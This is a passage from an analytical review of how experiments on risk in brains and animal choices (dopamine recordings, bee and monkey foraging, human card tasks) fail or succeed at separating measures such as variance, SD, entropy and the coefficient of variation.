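| $150 | 25 | 125 | 5 |
| $200 | 50 | 150 | 3 |

We would not expect a brain region to respond in opposite ways to gains of $99 and $101. The CV is a candidate only if the experimenter keeps the EV well away from zero.

The formula also implies that the absolute value of the CV in an even-chance gamble is at most 1 if the gamble has no losses and above 1 if it has both a gain and a loss. If a researcher mixes the two kinds, a high absolute CV therefore means that a loss is possible, and a region that responds only to possible losses may seem to encode the CV.

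The size of the loss is harder to rule out as an explanation. It equals the SD minus the EV, just as the size of the gain equals the SD plus the EV. Suppose a brain region responds only to the size of the possible loss, and more strongly when the loss is larger. A regression on EV and SD will give the SD a positive weight and the EV an equally large negative weight. The region will then appear to encode both value and risk. Bets of this form can't distinguish the two explanations, because the EV and SD of each bet determine its gain and loss exactly.

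Whether EV and SD are themselves correlated depends on how the experimenter chooses the amounts. If gains and losses vary independently, the correlation is

(variance of the gains − variance of the losses) / (variance of the gains + variance of the losses)

where the variances are taken across the bets in the set. It is zero if gains and losses are equally spread out. An experimenter who expects people to dislike losses may want to offer larger gains, for example $10 to $40 against losses of $5 to $20 in equally many even steps. The gains then have four times the variance of the losses, and EV and SD correlate at 0.6.

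### A fixed prize with a varying probability

Another common approach is to hold the prize constant and vary the probability p of winning it. The table uses a prize of 100 points. Loss probability is always zero in these gambles, even though the chance of winning nothing can be as high as 0.9.

| p | EV | Variance | SD | Entropy | Range | CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 900 | 30 | 0.47 | 100 | 3.00 |
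| 0.3 | 30 | 2,100 | 45.8 | 0.88 | 100 | 1.53 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 2,500 | 50 | 1 | 100 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 70 | 2,100 | 45.8 | 0.88 | 100 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 900 | 30 | 0.47 | 100 | 0.33 |

Variance, SD and entropy all rise until p reaches 0.5 and then fall symmetrically. Across the nine probabilities from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, variance and SD correlate at 0.998, variance and entropy at 0.999, and SD and entropy at 0.9997. If SD and entropy are the only measures in a regression, their VIF is above 1,500. For variance and SD, it is about 220. The collinearity is much worse than in the even-chance examples, and it now includes entropy.

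The SD is the prize times √(p(1 − p)) and the EV is the prize times p, so the CV is √((1 − p)/p), which falls steadily as p rises and does not depend on the prize. The CV correlates at only about −0.31 with variance, SD and entropy, but at −0.94 with the EV. A neuron that fires less for better gambles will therefore look much like one that encodes the CV. Together, EV and SD predict the CV with an R² of 0.97 over these nine probabilities, which gives a VIF of 37.

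In fixed-prize gambles, SD, variance and entropy are uncorrelated with EV because of the symmetry around p = 0.5, which makes these gambles attractive for separating value from risk. However, a zero correlation only rules out a linear relationship. With a prize of 100, the variance is always EV × (100 − EV), so the EV determines the variance. If a region responds most strongly to gambles of middling value, a linear regression will therefore make it appear to encode risk. Gambles with equal EVs, like the risky pictures of O'Neill and Schultz, rule out a preference for middling value as the explanation.

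### How the dopamine recordings narrowed the field

The dopamine recordings that Schultz and colleagues review began with fixed-prize gambles and later used other kinds. The experimenters ran three tests on macaques, and each test separates definitions of risk that coincide in another.

The first test varied the probability of a drop of juice, and the slow activation before the outcome was weaker at 0.25 and 0.75 than at 0.5. The range is the same at all three probabilities, so it can't explain the difference. The CV falls from 1.73 at 0.25 to 0.58 at 0.75, so a response that rises with the CV should be strongest at 0.25. This leaves variance, SD and entropy as possible explanations.

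In the second test, the experimenters kept the probability at 0.5 and used drops of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.5 ml. The activation grew with the size of the drop. Neither entropy nor the CV can explain this, because entropy is always 1 bit and the CV is always 1 when the probability of the prize is one half. But a larger drop also has a higher EV, and the SD equals the EV in these gambles, so the neurons might have been responding to value.

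The third test removed this possibility. Every trial now ended with juice, and only the amount was uncertain:

| Possible amounts | EV | SD | CV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 or 0.15 ml | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 0.15 or 0.5 ml | 0.325 | 0.175 | 0.54 |
| 0.05 or 0.5 ml | 0.275 | 0.225 | 0.82 |

The activation was strongest for the gamble between 0.05 and 0.5 ml, which has the highest SD but not the highest EV. This test alone would not have ruled out the CV, which ranks the three gambles in the same order as the SD, but the earlier tests had already ruled it out. Of the six measures, only variance and SD fit all three results.

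The argument holds only if the same quantity drives the activation in all three tests. The third test is also the narrowest, with 53 neurons from one monkey. Still, none of the three gamble sets could have singled out variance and SD alone.

### Risk that an animal has to work out for itself

In all the experiments so far, a picture or a pair of numbers showed the risk. In *Primate prefrontal neurons signal economic risk derived from the statistics of recent reward experience* (Grabenhorst, Tsutsui and colleagues, 2019), two monkeys chose repeatedly between two objects without being told how likely each was to give a reward. An object's reward probability rose on every trial in which the monkey did not choose it, and returned to a base level after the monkey chose it. The base level changed about every 50 to 150 trials. The monkeys adjusted their choices to these changes, and when the objects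 had equal value, they preferred the riskier one.

The researchers calculated an object's risk as the variance implied by its current probability of reward. Of 205 task-related neurons in dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, 102 had activity that varied with this risk. The regression included the probability of reward as a separate term, which limits how much a response to value can be mistaken for a response to risk. For one neuron they describe in detail, one object's risk had a significant weight, but neither object's probability did.

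The amount of juice never changed, so this is a fixed-prize set. The activity of fifty per cent of the neurons could reflect variance, SD or entropy. Grabenhorst and colleagues do not claim otherwise. They say that they consider only variance, as the most basic definition, and mention skewness and kurtosis (the weight of extreme payoffs) as other feasible measures.

They also calculated subjective risk from the rewards the monkey had received for an object over the preceding ten trials, giving recent trials more weight. This measure is closer to what an animal could know, but it still doesn't separate variance, SD and entropy, because each outcome is either nothing or the same amount of juice. If the ten trials counted equally, the share of rewarded trials would determine all three.

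### Winning or losing a fixed stake

In some tasks the player loses a stake instead of winning nothing. Preuschoff (2007) describes an influential experiment of this kind in *Neural Representations of Expected Reward and Risk during Gambling*. She had published it the year before with Bossaerts and Quartz as *Neural Differentiation of Expected Reward and Risk in Human Subcortical Structures*. Nineteen people each played 90 rounds of a card game in a brain scanner, using a deck numbered from 1 to 10. In each round they bet $1 on whether the second card would be higher or lower than the first. Then they saw the first card and, about seven seconds later, the second.

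The first card changes the probability of winning, p. If someone has bet on "higher" and the first card is a 3, seven of the nine remaining cards win, so p is 7/9. The ten possible first cards give ten probabilities, from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/9. The EV in dollars is 2p − 1 and the variance is 4p(1 − p). EV and variance are uncorrelated across these ten probabilities, but here too EV determines the variance, which equals 1 − EV².

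Preuschoff found that within a second of the first card, activity in the ventral striatum and putamen, deep in the brain, increased linearly with p. Later in the waiting period, activity in the ventral striatum, midbrain and thalamus was highest at middling probabilities and lowest at 0 and 1. A curve shaped like the variance explained 80 to 89 per cent of the differences between the average responses at the ten probabilities.

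Regions that followed the SD or entropy would also fit the variance curve this well. The curve would still explain 94 per cent of the differences in a region's activity if that activity followed the SD perfectly, and 99 per cent if it followed entropy perfectly. The fits that Preuschoff reports are lower than either figure, so ordinary measurement noise is enough to hide which of the three definitions the regions follow.

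Preuschoff acknowledges that several measures of uncertainty peak at p = 0.5. She prefers variance to entropy because the firing of dopamine neurons also depends on the size of the reward, which entropy ignores. This is a good argument about dopamine neurons in monkeys, but applying it to her human participants assumes that their signal also comes from dopamine neurons and would have grown with the stake, which was always $1. She kept the stake constant because earlier work suggested that a more complex task can activate the brain structures she was studying.

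Preuschoff also designed the card game so that there was nothing to learn. Some researchers had explained the slow activation in monkeys as a by-product of learning, in which prediction errors (the differences between expected and actual rewards) spread backwards from the outcome to earlier moments. Every round of the game starts with a new deck, so past outcomes don't help players bet better. She found no sign that previous wins or losses affected the group's choices.

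The experiment is a better test of the range than of entropy. The range is $2 whenever both outcomes are possible and zero when p is 0 or 1. If activity followed the range, it would be equal at the eight middle probabilities and low at the two ends. Preuschoff tested this pattern to check that the variance curve didn't fit well only because of the two ends. The variance curve fit significantly better than this pattern in all four areas she examined (the midbrain, the thalamus, and the left and right ventral striatum), which is also evidence against the range.

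The CV is a poor candidate here. When the player places the bet, the EV is zero, so the CV is undefined. Once the first card is visible, the CV is −8.9 at p = 4/9 and 8.9 at p = 5/9, although the two gambles hardly differ. Dividing by the absolute value of the EV removes this jump and produces a peak in the middle, and the CV then correlates with variance at 0.76. But it more than triples between p = 3/9 and p = 4/9, while the variance grows by 11 per cent. If activity followed this version of the CV exactly, the variance curve would explain only 58 per cent of the differences between average responses, well below what Preuschoff found.

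The most problematic overlap is between loss probability and EV. A player who does not win loses, so the loss probability is 1 − p, or (1 − EV)/2. Its correlation with EV is therefore exactly −1, as in every task with fixed win and loss amounts. Preuschoff calls the early striatal signal "expected reward", but if risk is defined as loss probability, the data would also fit a risk signal that decreases as risk increases. Whether this experiment found one risk signal or two therefore depends on the definition of risk.

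### Three fixed payoffs with random probabilities

A third payoff allows the measures to differ more. Consider gambles that pay 0, 50 or 100 points with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the form that Zhu, Yan and Griffiths used with a language model. Range and loss probability do not vary in them, but the other four measures do. The variance is

2,500 × [(p₁ + p₃) − (p₃ − p₁)²]

Variance and entropy no longer peak at the same gamble when there are three possible payoffs, 0, 50 and 100. Variance is highest, at 2,500, when 0 and 100 each have a probability of one half, which gives an entropy of 1 bit. Entropy is highest, at 1.58 bits, when all three payoffs are equally likely, which gives a variance of 1,667.

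How strongly the measures correlate depends on how the experimenter draws the probabilities. If every combination of three probabilities that add up to 1 is equally likely, swapping p₁ and p₃ turns a gamble into another that is equally likely. The swap changes the EV to 100 minus the EV but doesn't change the variance, SD or entropy. Each gamble with a high EV therefore has a counterpart with a low EV and the same risk, so all three measures are uncorrelated with the EV.

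The correlation between variance and entropy takes a little more work. Under this way of drawing probabilities, which statisticians call a Dirichlet distribution with all parameters equal to 1, the average of p₁ᵃ × p₂ᵇ × p₃ᶜ is

2 × a! × b! × c! / (a + b + c + 2)!

Let v be the variance divided by 2,500. Multiplying out v and v² and applying the formula to each term gives an average of 1/2 for v and 3/10 for v², so the variance of v is 3/10 − 1/4 = 0.05. Let h be the entropy in natural logarithms, which simplify the algebra and do not affect the correlation. The averages that involve logarithms come from replacing the factorials in the formula with gamma functions and differentiating with respect to an exponent. The average of h is 5/6 and its variance is 0.0386. The average of v × h is 0.4417, so the covariance is 0.4417 − 1/2 × 5/6 = 0.025. Dividing this by the square root of 0.05 × 0.0386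 gives a correlation of 0.57.

With only these two measures in a regression, the VIF is about 1.5, compared with more than 500 for variance and entropy in the fixed-prize gambles. The CV is also easier to separate from the EV and SD, with a VIF of 2.6 instead of 37 in a regression with both. It still falls as the EV rises, with a correlation of −0.78, but its correlation with the SD is only 0.07. Variance and SD still have a correlation of 0.99 and a VIF of about 45.

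These figures depend on how the probabilities are drawn. Dividing three random numbers between 0 and 1 by their sum also gives probabilities that add up to 1, but it produces more gambles in which the three payoffs are about equally likely. EV would still be uncorrelated with variance, SD and entropy, because a gamble and its mirror image would still be equally likely to be drawn. The other correlations would have to be recalculated, preferably from the gambles that the participants or the model actually received.

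Here too, risk is uncorrelated with the EV but still depends on it. A gamble with an EV close to 0 or 100 must have a low variance, since nearly all of its probability is on one payoff. At an EV of 50, the variance can be anything from 0 to 2,500. The average variance is therefore higher for middling EVs, and a curved response to value can still look like a response to risk. An analyst can check for this by comparing gambles with the same EV but different variances, which is not possible with the fixed-prize gambles.

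The table shows which definitions each kind of gamble set can tell apart. It omits the pairing of variance and SD, which coincide in every set.

| Gamble set | Constant | Tied exactly | Strongly correlated | Can be separated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-chance, no losses, one EV | Entropy, loss probability | SD, CV and range | None | None |
| Even-chance, no losses, several EVs | Entropy, loss probability | SD and range | Depends on the gambles; EV and SD together may predict the CV | CV from SD, given enough gambles |
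| Even-chance, one gain and one loss | Entropy, loss probability | SD and range; size of the loss and SD − EV | Depends on the amounts | SD from EV; the CV is undefined if gain equals loss |
| Fixed prize, p from 0.1 to 0.9 | Range, loss probability | Variance and EV × (prize − EV) | Variance, SD and entropy (above 0.997); CV and EV (−0.94) | Variance, SD and entropy from EV, if the response to EV is linear |
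| Fixed stake won or lost, p from 0.1 to 0.9 | Range | Loss probability and EV | Variance, SD and entropy (above 0.997) | Variance, SD and entropy from loss probability; the CV is undefined at p = 0.5 |
| Payoffs of 0, 50 and 100, all probabilities equally likely | Range, loss probability | None | CV and EV (−0.78) | Entropy from variance (0.57); CV from SD (0.07) |

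## The evidence that animals' risk sensitivity follows the coefficient of variation

The main evidence for the CV as a measure of risk comes from the choices of foraging animals, especially bees. In a typical experiment, an animal chooses repeatedly between two sources of food. One always gives the same amount, while the other gives an amount that varies around the same average. The animal has to learn what each source gives by trying both.

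In *Parameters of variable reward distributions that affect risk sensitivity in honey bees*, Drezner-Levy and Shafir (2007) strapped each bee into a small tube and blew two odours at it, one from the left and one from the right. They noted which way the bee turned its head, then fed it the amount of sugar solution assigned to the odour on that side. In one condition, one odour always brought 0.5 µl, and the other brought 2.5 µl one time in five and otherwise nothing. Each bee had 24 trials, and the researchers analysed the last five in which it stuck out its proboscis in response.

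An animal is risk averse if it chooses the constant option more than half the time, and risk seeking if it chooses the variable option more often. Its risk sensitivity is how far its proportion of choices for either option is from one half. Since both options have the same EV, a preference shows that the animal responds to some kind of variability, but not which kind, because the variable option is riskier by every measure except loss probability. To compare the measures, researchers have to look at how the strength of the preference changes across pairs of options.

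### The energy budget rule

Whether an animal should avoid variability may depend on how hungry it is. *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging* (Houston and Rosenström, 2023) describes the best-known theory of this, the energy budget rule, which Stephens proposed in 1981. A small bird in winter must have enough energy at dusk to survive the night. Under the rule, it should choose the more variable food source if it expects to fall short, because it can survive only if it finds more food than expected, and the less variable source if it expects to have more than enough.

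Suppose the bird needs 100 units of energy and expects to have 90 at dusk, whichever source it uses. If its total at dusk is normally distributed with an SD of 5 units, its chance of survival is 2 per cent. With an SD of 20, the chance is 31 per cent. If the bird expects to have 110 units instead, its chance is 98 per cent with an SD of 5 and 69 per cent with an SD of 20.

The rule gives no reason to expect animals to follow the CV. The bird's chance of survival depends on the gap between its expected total and the amount it needs, divided by the SD of the total. The food's EV affects the gap, but the rule doesn't divide the SD by the EV, as the CV does.

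The evidence for the rule is also weak. Houston and Rosenström cite a count in which only 10 of 35 studies that manipulated the energy budget found the predicted switch between risk aversion and risk seeking. Banschbach and Waddington (1994), in *Risk-sensitive foraging in honey bees*, offered bees a constant 20 per cent sugar solution or a variable one of 10 or 30 per cent. Individual bees differed in their preferences, and the amount of honey in the colony had no effect. *Both the past and the present affect risk-sensitive decisions* (2010) reports that rufous hummingbirds' choices also depended on the energetic conditions before the test. Still, the rule is why the analyses below treat hungry and well-fed animals separately.

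### Shafir's meta-analysis

By 2000, many studies had found that animals were risk-averse when food amounts varied, and others had found them indifferent to the risk. Shafir (2000), in *Risk-sensitive foraging*, suggested that the studies disagreed because their variable options had different coefficients of variation. Weber, Shafir and Blais, in *Predicting Risk Sensitivity in Humans and Lower Animals*, report in detail his analysis of experiments in which wasps, bees, fish and birds chose between constant and variable amounts of sugar solution, seeds or mealworms. In 49 experiments the animals had a positive energy budget, meaning the available food was enough to survive on. In the other 8 they had a negative energy budget.

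With a positive budget, the fitted line for the share of choices going to the constant option was about 0.53 + 0.1 × CV, which gives 63 per cent when the CV is 1 and 73 per cent when it is 2. R² was 0.33, which is substantial for such a mixture of species and foods. With a negative budget, the line was 0.52 − 0.12 × CV, so animals became more risk seeking as the CV rose. R² was higher, at 0.42, but with so few experiments the result was not significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Five of the eight data points also came from a single study of birds, which were trained relatively little so that they would not go hungry for long.

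These regressions show that the CV predicts choices, but not that it does so better than variance or SD. An SD of 2 µl of nectar can't be compared directly with an SD of 2 mealworms. The CV has no unit, which is why Shafir could pool the experiments. Entropy and skewness don't depend on the unit either, so Weber and colleagues could have tested them against the CV across all the experiments, but they compare the CV only with variance, SD and EV.

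The pattern also may not hold for all animals. Shafir found a strong effect of the CV in nectar feeders, both insects and birds, but no significant effect in other animals. He points out that the studies of other animals covered only a narrow range of CVs and tested fewer subjects per condition, so they may have missed an effect.

Weber and colleagues' analysis is also limited because it uses the choices of groups and assumes that all members of a group are alike. If 70 per cent of choices go to the constant option, each animal may choose it 70 per cent of the time, or 70 per cent of the animals may always choose it and the rest never. A group average of 50 per cent can come from indifferent animals or from animals with strong but opposite preferences. Banschbach and Waddington's bees differed in their preferences, which suggests that members of a group may not be alike.

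### Comparing the measures in bees and wasps

To compare the CV with measures that have a unit, Weber and colleagues use a subset of Shafir's experiments in which bees or wasps chose between volumes of nectar. They predict risk sensitivity from one measure at a time:

| Predictor | R² |
|---|---|
| CV | 0.71 |
| SD | 0.00 |
| Variance | 0.01 |
| EV (amount of sugar) | 0.04 |

This is the most striking result in favour of the CV, but it is based on about a dozen data points. If these points were independent, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the R² of the CV would run from about 0.27 to 0.91, and the R² of the SD could be as high as 0.33. Several experiments by the same laboratory are unlikely to be fully independent, so the true uncertainty is larger.

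The table also doesn't rule out that the insects respond to SD and EV separately. Suppose a higher SD makes an insect more risk averse and a higher EV makes it less so. In experiments where larger rewards are also more variable, the two effects can cancel out, so that SD and EV predict choices well together but not alone. Putting SD and EV into one regression and comparing its fit with that of the CV would test this.

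An option with empty rewards, meaning one that sometimes gives nothing, tends to have a high CV. Shafir found no significant effect of empty rewards on risk sensitivity, and concluded that they had appeared to matter in some earlier studies only because options with empty rewards have higher CVs. But the CV might also appear to matter only because high-CV options tend to include empty rewards. An experiment has to vary the two separately to distinguish these explanations, as Drezner-Levy and Shafir later did.

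### People choosing between described gambles

Weber and colleagues also looked for the CV pattern in people. They found 20 studies with 226 choices between a sure outcome and a two-outcome gamble of equal EV. The choices were about money, jobs, time or human lives. As the CV rose, people chose the sure option more often when the outcomes were framed as gains and less often when they were framed as losses.

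A comparison of the measures again requires a common unit, which leaves 62 choices about monetary gains and 38 about monetary losses:

| Measure of risk in the regression | R² for gains | R² for losses |
|---|---|---|
| CV | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Variance | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| SD | 0.53 | 0.58 |

The measure of risk accounts for only part of each R², because the regressions also include the participants' age and nationality, whether the money was real, the probability of the lower payoff and other variables. For gains, the CV explains 16 per cent of the variation that these other variables leave unexplained, and variance and SD each explain 9 per cent. For losses, none of the three measures is significant.

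In about half of the choices about monetary gains, the gamble could pay nothing. The CV of such a gamble depends only on the probability of winning, so it adds no new information to a regression that already includes the probability of the lower payoff. For these gambles, the CV can improve the fit only by capturing nonlinearity in how people respond to probability.

Weber and colleagues accept that the human evidence is less compelling than the animal evidence. They suggest this is because all 226 choices came from studies that told people the payoffs and probabilities, whereas animals have to learn them from experience.

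### People learning from experience

To test this explanation, Weber and colleagues gave 110 students at Ohio State University a task like that of a foraging animal. Each student saw two decks of 50 cards. Every card in one deck showed the same amount of money, while each card in the other showed either a larger amount or $0. Students could turn over cards from either deck, putting each one back, until they had an idea which deck was better, which took about 20 cards on average. They then chose a deck to draw from. After five pairs of decks, a die roll determined which of the five draws the student would be paid for.

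In a second experiment, 55 other students chose between the same options, but instead of sampling cards, they saw pie charts showing all payoffs and probabilities.

| Sure amount | Gamble | Variance | CV | Chose sure amount after sampling | Chose sure amount after description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $10 with probability 0.1 | 9 | 3 | 68% | 40% |
| $3 | $6 with probability 0.5 | 9 | 1 | 39% | 25% |
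| $9 | $10 with probability 0.9 | 9 | 0.33 | 24% | 72% |
| $1 | $2 with probability 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 58% | 24% |
| $6 | $12 with probability 0.5 | 36 | 1 | 42% | 45% |

The first three gambles have the same variance but different CVs. If variance determined the choices, the share choosing the sure amount would be the same for all three, but after sampling it falls from 68 to 24 per cent. The second, fourth and fifth gambles have the same CV but different variances. Among these the share varies less, although the gap between 58 and 39 per cent is still large for groups of 110. So the CV predicts these choices better than variance does, but not perfectly.

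The next table shows how strongly the share choosing the sure amount correlates with each measure across the five gambles. For choices made after sampling, Weber and colleagues report the correlations with variance, CV and EV. The other correlations can be calculated from their percentages. Loss probability is zero in all five gambles.

| Measure | Correlation after sampling | Correlation after description |
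|---|---|---|
| Variance | −0.22 | 0.23 |
| SD | −0.29 | 0.33 |
| CV | 0.84 | −0.29 |
| Entropy | 0.01 | −0.69 |
| Range | −0.27 | 0.67 |
| EV | −0.90 | 0.86 |
| Probability of winning | −0.91 | 0.58 |

After sampling, the CV is the only measure of risk with a strong correlation, but the EV and the probability of winning correlate even more strongly. In the three gambles with a variance of 9, the CV is 3 divided by the EV, so the drop from 68 to 24 per cent could be due to either. Weber and colleagues note that adding the CV to a regression that already contains the EV raises R² from 0.80 to 0.91. But with five data points and two predictors, chance alone would produce an improvement at least this large about a quarter of the time.

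More data help to separate the CV from the EV. A similar card experiment by Hertwig and others, with 26 participants in Israel, repeated the first and third pairs, and the shares choosing the sure amount were 76 and 22 per cent. It also added two new pairs, which offered $3 for sure against either $32 with probability 0.1 or $4 with probability 0.8. The shares choosing the sure $3 were 80 and 12 per cent. In Weber and colleagues' regression on all nine results, CV and EV together have an R² of 0.85, and only the CV is significant. Variance and EV together have an R² of 0.66.

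But these data can't separate the CV from the probability of winning, because every gamble in the nine pairs pays either a prize or nothing. A regression on this probability alone has an R² of 0.90, higher than that of CV and EV together. People may therefore have learned to avoid decks that rarely paid, without tracking anything like the SD relative to the EV. Some probably never saw the rare winning card, since someone who draws ten cards from a deck where one card in ten wins has a 35 per cent chance of seeing only losing cards.

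When students read the same probabilities off a chart instead of sampling cards, the CV had a weak correlation in the opposite direction to the one in the first experiment. Most of these students preferred a sure $9 to a 90 per cent chance of $10, whereas most of those who had sampled cards preferred the gamble.

### Varying the CV while the SD stays fixed

Drezner-Levy and Shafir tested the CV in bees with options that they designed for the purpose. In four of their conditions, the variance of the reward was always 1 µl², so the SD was always 1 µl. The CV was either 1 or 2, and the variable option either did or did not include empty rewards. The table shows how often the bees chose the constant option:

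| | CV of 1 | CV of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Variable option sometimes empty | 67% | 86% |
| Variable option never empty | 56% | 49% |

Doubling the CV made bees more risk averse when the variable option was sometimes empty. Variance and SD can't explain this, because they did not change. When the variable option always gave some reward, doubling the CV did not have this effect, and the bees had no clear preference at either CV. The interaction between the CV and empty rewards was significant (p = 0.001).

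The two conditions with a CV of 2 gave very different results, although their options were similar. The sometimes-empty option gave 2.5 µl with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. The other gave its high reward with probability 0.14, and its SD of 1 µl and EV of 0.5 µl imply rewards of about 3 µl and 0.1 µl. Replacing nothing with about 0.1 µl thus appears to have removed a very strong preference. It may not have been the only cause, because the high reward was also rarer and the skewness therefore greater. Drezner-Levy and Shafir leave open which change mattered.

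Two further conditions provide better support for the CV. The variable option was again empty four times out of five, which kept the CV at 2, but the researchers scaled all amounts up or down. The variance ranged from 0.16 to 2.56 µl² across these two conditions and the original one. The bees chose the constant option between 74 and 86 per cent of the time, with no significant differences between conditions. This is hard to reconcile with a preference that depends on variance, SD or range alone, since the SD and range were four times as large in the condition with the largest rewards as in the one with the smallest. The result fits the CV, but it again fits the probability of an empty reward equally well.

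Tests of this kind are limited because nobody can change the CV at a fixed SD without also changing the EV. Drezner-Levy and Shafir had to halve the average reward from 1 to 0.5 µl to double the CV. Their scaled conditions help address this problem, because the EV varied from 0.2 to 0.8 µl without a significant effect on choices.

Other experiments with honey bees had similar results. Shafir, Wiegmann and colleagues (1999) found that very few bees developed a preference when the variable option was never empty (*Risk-sensitive foraging: Choice behaviour of honeybees in response to variability in volume of reward*). Drezner-Levy and Shafir cite two studies of free-flying bees in which the variable option was sometimes empty. The bees chose the constant option about 65 per cent of the time at a CV of 1.73 and about 75 per cent at a CV of 2.24. Shafir, Menda and Smith (2005) report that the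 risk aversion of worker bees depends on the CV (*Caste-specific differences in risk sensitivity in honeybees, Apis mellifera*). Workers were more risk averse than drones, which do not forage on flowers, so the CV is not the only factor that affects risk aversion.

The pattern does not clearly extend to variation in sugar concentration. Drezner-Levy and Shafir ran three conditions in which the reward's volume stayed the same but its concentration varied, with CVs of 0.44, 0.80 and 1.33. The bees' choices did not differ significantly from an even split in any of them. The highest CV should have produced clear risk aversion, although these options again had no empty rewards and some were strongly skewed.

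### Birds, rats and primates

Houston and Rosenström consider the reviews by Shafir and by Weber and colleagues out of date. They list 15 studies in which animals preferred an even chance of a small or a large reward to a certain reward equal to the average of the two. The animals were pigeons, Siberian jays, rats, gorillas, orangutans, capuchin monkeys, rhesus macaques and humans. Shafir's line for well-fed animals predicts the opposite preference. The CV is at most 1 in an even-chance experiment without losses, so the line predicts that up to 63 per cent of choices will go to the constant option. The weaker claim that a higher CV strengthens whatever preference an animal has could still be true given these results.

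Other results are hard to explain with either version. Rufous hummingbirds preferred an option with intermediate variance to both a constant and a highly variable one with the same EV. CV, SD and variance all rank options with equal EVs in the same order, so a consistent preference for lower or higher values of any of the three can't explain the birds' choices. In another experiment, gorillas and orangutans were indifferent to risk when a single cup either did or did not hide a reward, but risk seeking when the reward was under one of several cups. The researchers matched the probabilities, so the CV was the same in both procedures.

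Many of the brain recordings used in the debate about risk codes come from rhesus macaques. *Contextual Factors Explain Risk-Seeking Preferences in Rhesus Monkeys* (Heilbronner and Hayden, 2013) defines risk as the CV, citing Weber and colleagues. Yet the early experiments on macaques do not favour the CV over the SD. In a 2005 study by McCoy and Platt, described in *Nonhuman gamblers*, monkeys chose between a fixed amount of juice and an even chance of more or less. They chose the risky option more often as the spread of the amounts grew, but the average never changed, so the CV and SD rose in exact proportion.

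Xu and Kralik (2014), in *Risky business*, tested whether macaques seek risk only because the stakes in such experiments are tiny. They replaced juice with pieces of food, made the rewards larger, ran fewer trials, and used more variable options that sometimes gave nothing. The monkeys still preferred the risky options unless the safe option had a higher expected value. In bees, empty rewards and a high coefficient of variation are associated with strong risk aversion, so the bee results do not generalise to these monkeys.

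Eisenreich, Hayden and Zimmermann (2019), in *Macaques are risk-averse in a freely moving foraging task*, varied the CV while holding the spread of rewards fixed. Three monkeys moved between four juice feeders in a large cage. In the standard condition, a feeder gave 2 ml at the first press of its lever and 0.125 ml less at each further press, until the monkey left and the feeder refilled. At two of the feeders, each reward was randomly 1 ml larger or smaller. In the rich condition, rewards started at 4 ml and fell by 0.25 ml per press, but the random change was still 1 ml. The SD at the first press was therefore 1 ml in both conditions, while the CV fell from 0.5 to 0.25.

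The number of times a monkey pressed the lever before leaving indicates how much it valued a feeder:

| Monkey | Standard: safe feeder | Standard: risky feeder | Rich: safe feeder | Rich: risky feeder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 9.1 | 8.2 | 8.8 | 11.3 |
| K | 10.0 | 8.7 | 6.5 | 7.6 |
| Y | 10.7 | 9.5 | 4.4 | 5.9 |

All three monkeys stayed longer at safe feeders in the standard condition and longer at risky feeders in the rich one. The reversal was statistically clear for C and Y but marginal for K (p = 0.07). An aversion to SD alone would predict no change between conditions. An aversion to the CV predicts a weaker effect of risk in the rich condition, but not a preference for risk. The risky feeders gave slightly larger rewards on average after many presses, because a reward could not fall below zero, but this happened in both conditions and began later in the rich one.

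There are also reasons to doubt that the CV caused the change. All three monkeys went through the standard condition first, so practice could have contributed, and the rich condition offered twice as much juice. The monkeys showed a preference between safe and risky feeders only in how long they stayed, not in where they went next. Two of the three had also done a computerised gambling task, where they chose the riskier of two equally valuable options about two thirds of the time.

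The amount of food available may influence risk preferences independently of the CV. *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task* describes an experiment in which rats moved between two arenas where food pellets arrived less and less often. The standard and risky schedules had the same average rate of reward but differed in variability. The rats waited either 5 or 30 seconds in a corridor between arenas. A shorter wait makes the environment richer but does not change the CV of either schedule. If preferences shift with the wait, the CV of the schedule cannot explain the shift, and a similar effect could account for the change in Eisenreich and colleagues' monkeys.

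## What the animal evidence implies for choosing a risk code

Choices that follow the CV do not show that a brain represents the CV. Weber and colleagues present the CV as a statistical predictor of choice, which works regardless of the process behind the choices. They also describe two processes that could produce the pattern without calculating an SD, an EV or their ratio.

### Memory errors that grow with the amount

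The first process starts from Weber's law, according to which the smallest difference that people and animals can notice is a constant proportion of the quantity. Someone who can only just tell 100 grams from 102 grams will need a difference of 20 grams at 1,000 grams. Bateson and Kacelnik (1995) report results consistent with this law in starlings' memory for amounts of food.

Scalar utility theory derives risk preferences from such memory errors, as do the models in *Risky Choice and Weber's Law* (Kacelnik and Brito e Abreu, 1998). In Weber and colleagues' summary of the theory, an animal remembers each amount as a bell curve whose mean and SD are both proportional to the amount. It remembers a gamble as a mixture of the curves for the possible payoffs, weighted by how often each payoff occurs. In the simplest version, the animal draws one value at random from its memory of each option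 and chooses the option with the higher value.

Suppose the SD of each memory is half the amount, and the animal chooses between a sure 5 units of food and an even chance of 2 or 8. Half the time, the value it draws for the gamble comes from its memory of 2, and it then takes the sure option with a probability of 0.87. When the value comes from its memory of 8, that probability is 0.26. On average, the animal takes the sure option 56 per cent of the time. It is risk averse because it remembers 8 less precisely than 2, so the value it draws for 8 falls below the value for 5 more often than the value for 2 exceeds it.

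| Sure amount | Gamble | SD | CV | Chooses the sure amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 or 8 | 3 | 0.6 | 56% |
| 10 | 4 or 16 | 6 | 0.6 | 56% |
| 10 | 7 or 13 | 3 | 0.3 | 52% |

Doubling all amounts doubles the errors, so the choices stay the same. Adding 5 units to every payoff makes the amounts harder to tell apart and weakens the preference. An observer would conclude that the animal follows the CV, although it only compares two remembered amounts. Its memory of the gamble contains enough information to work out the CV, and a good decoder might recover it. But no later stage uses the CV, so the animal does not represent it under Kriegeskorte and Douglas's definition.

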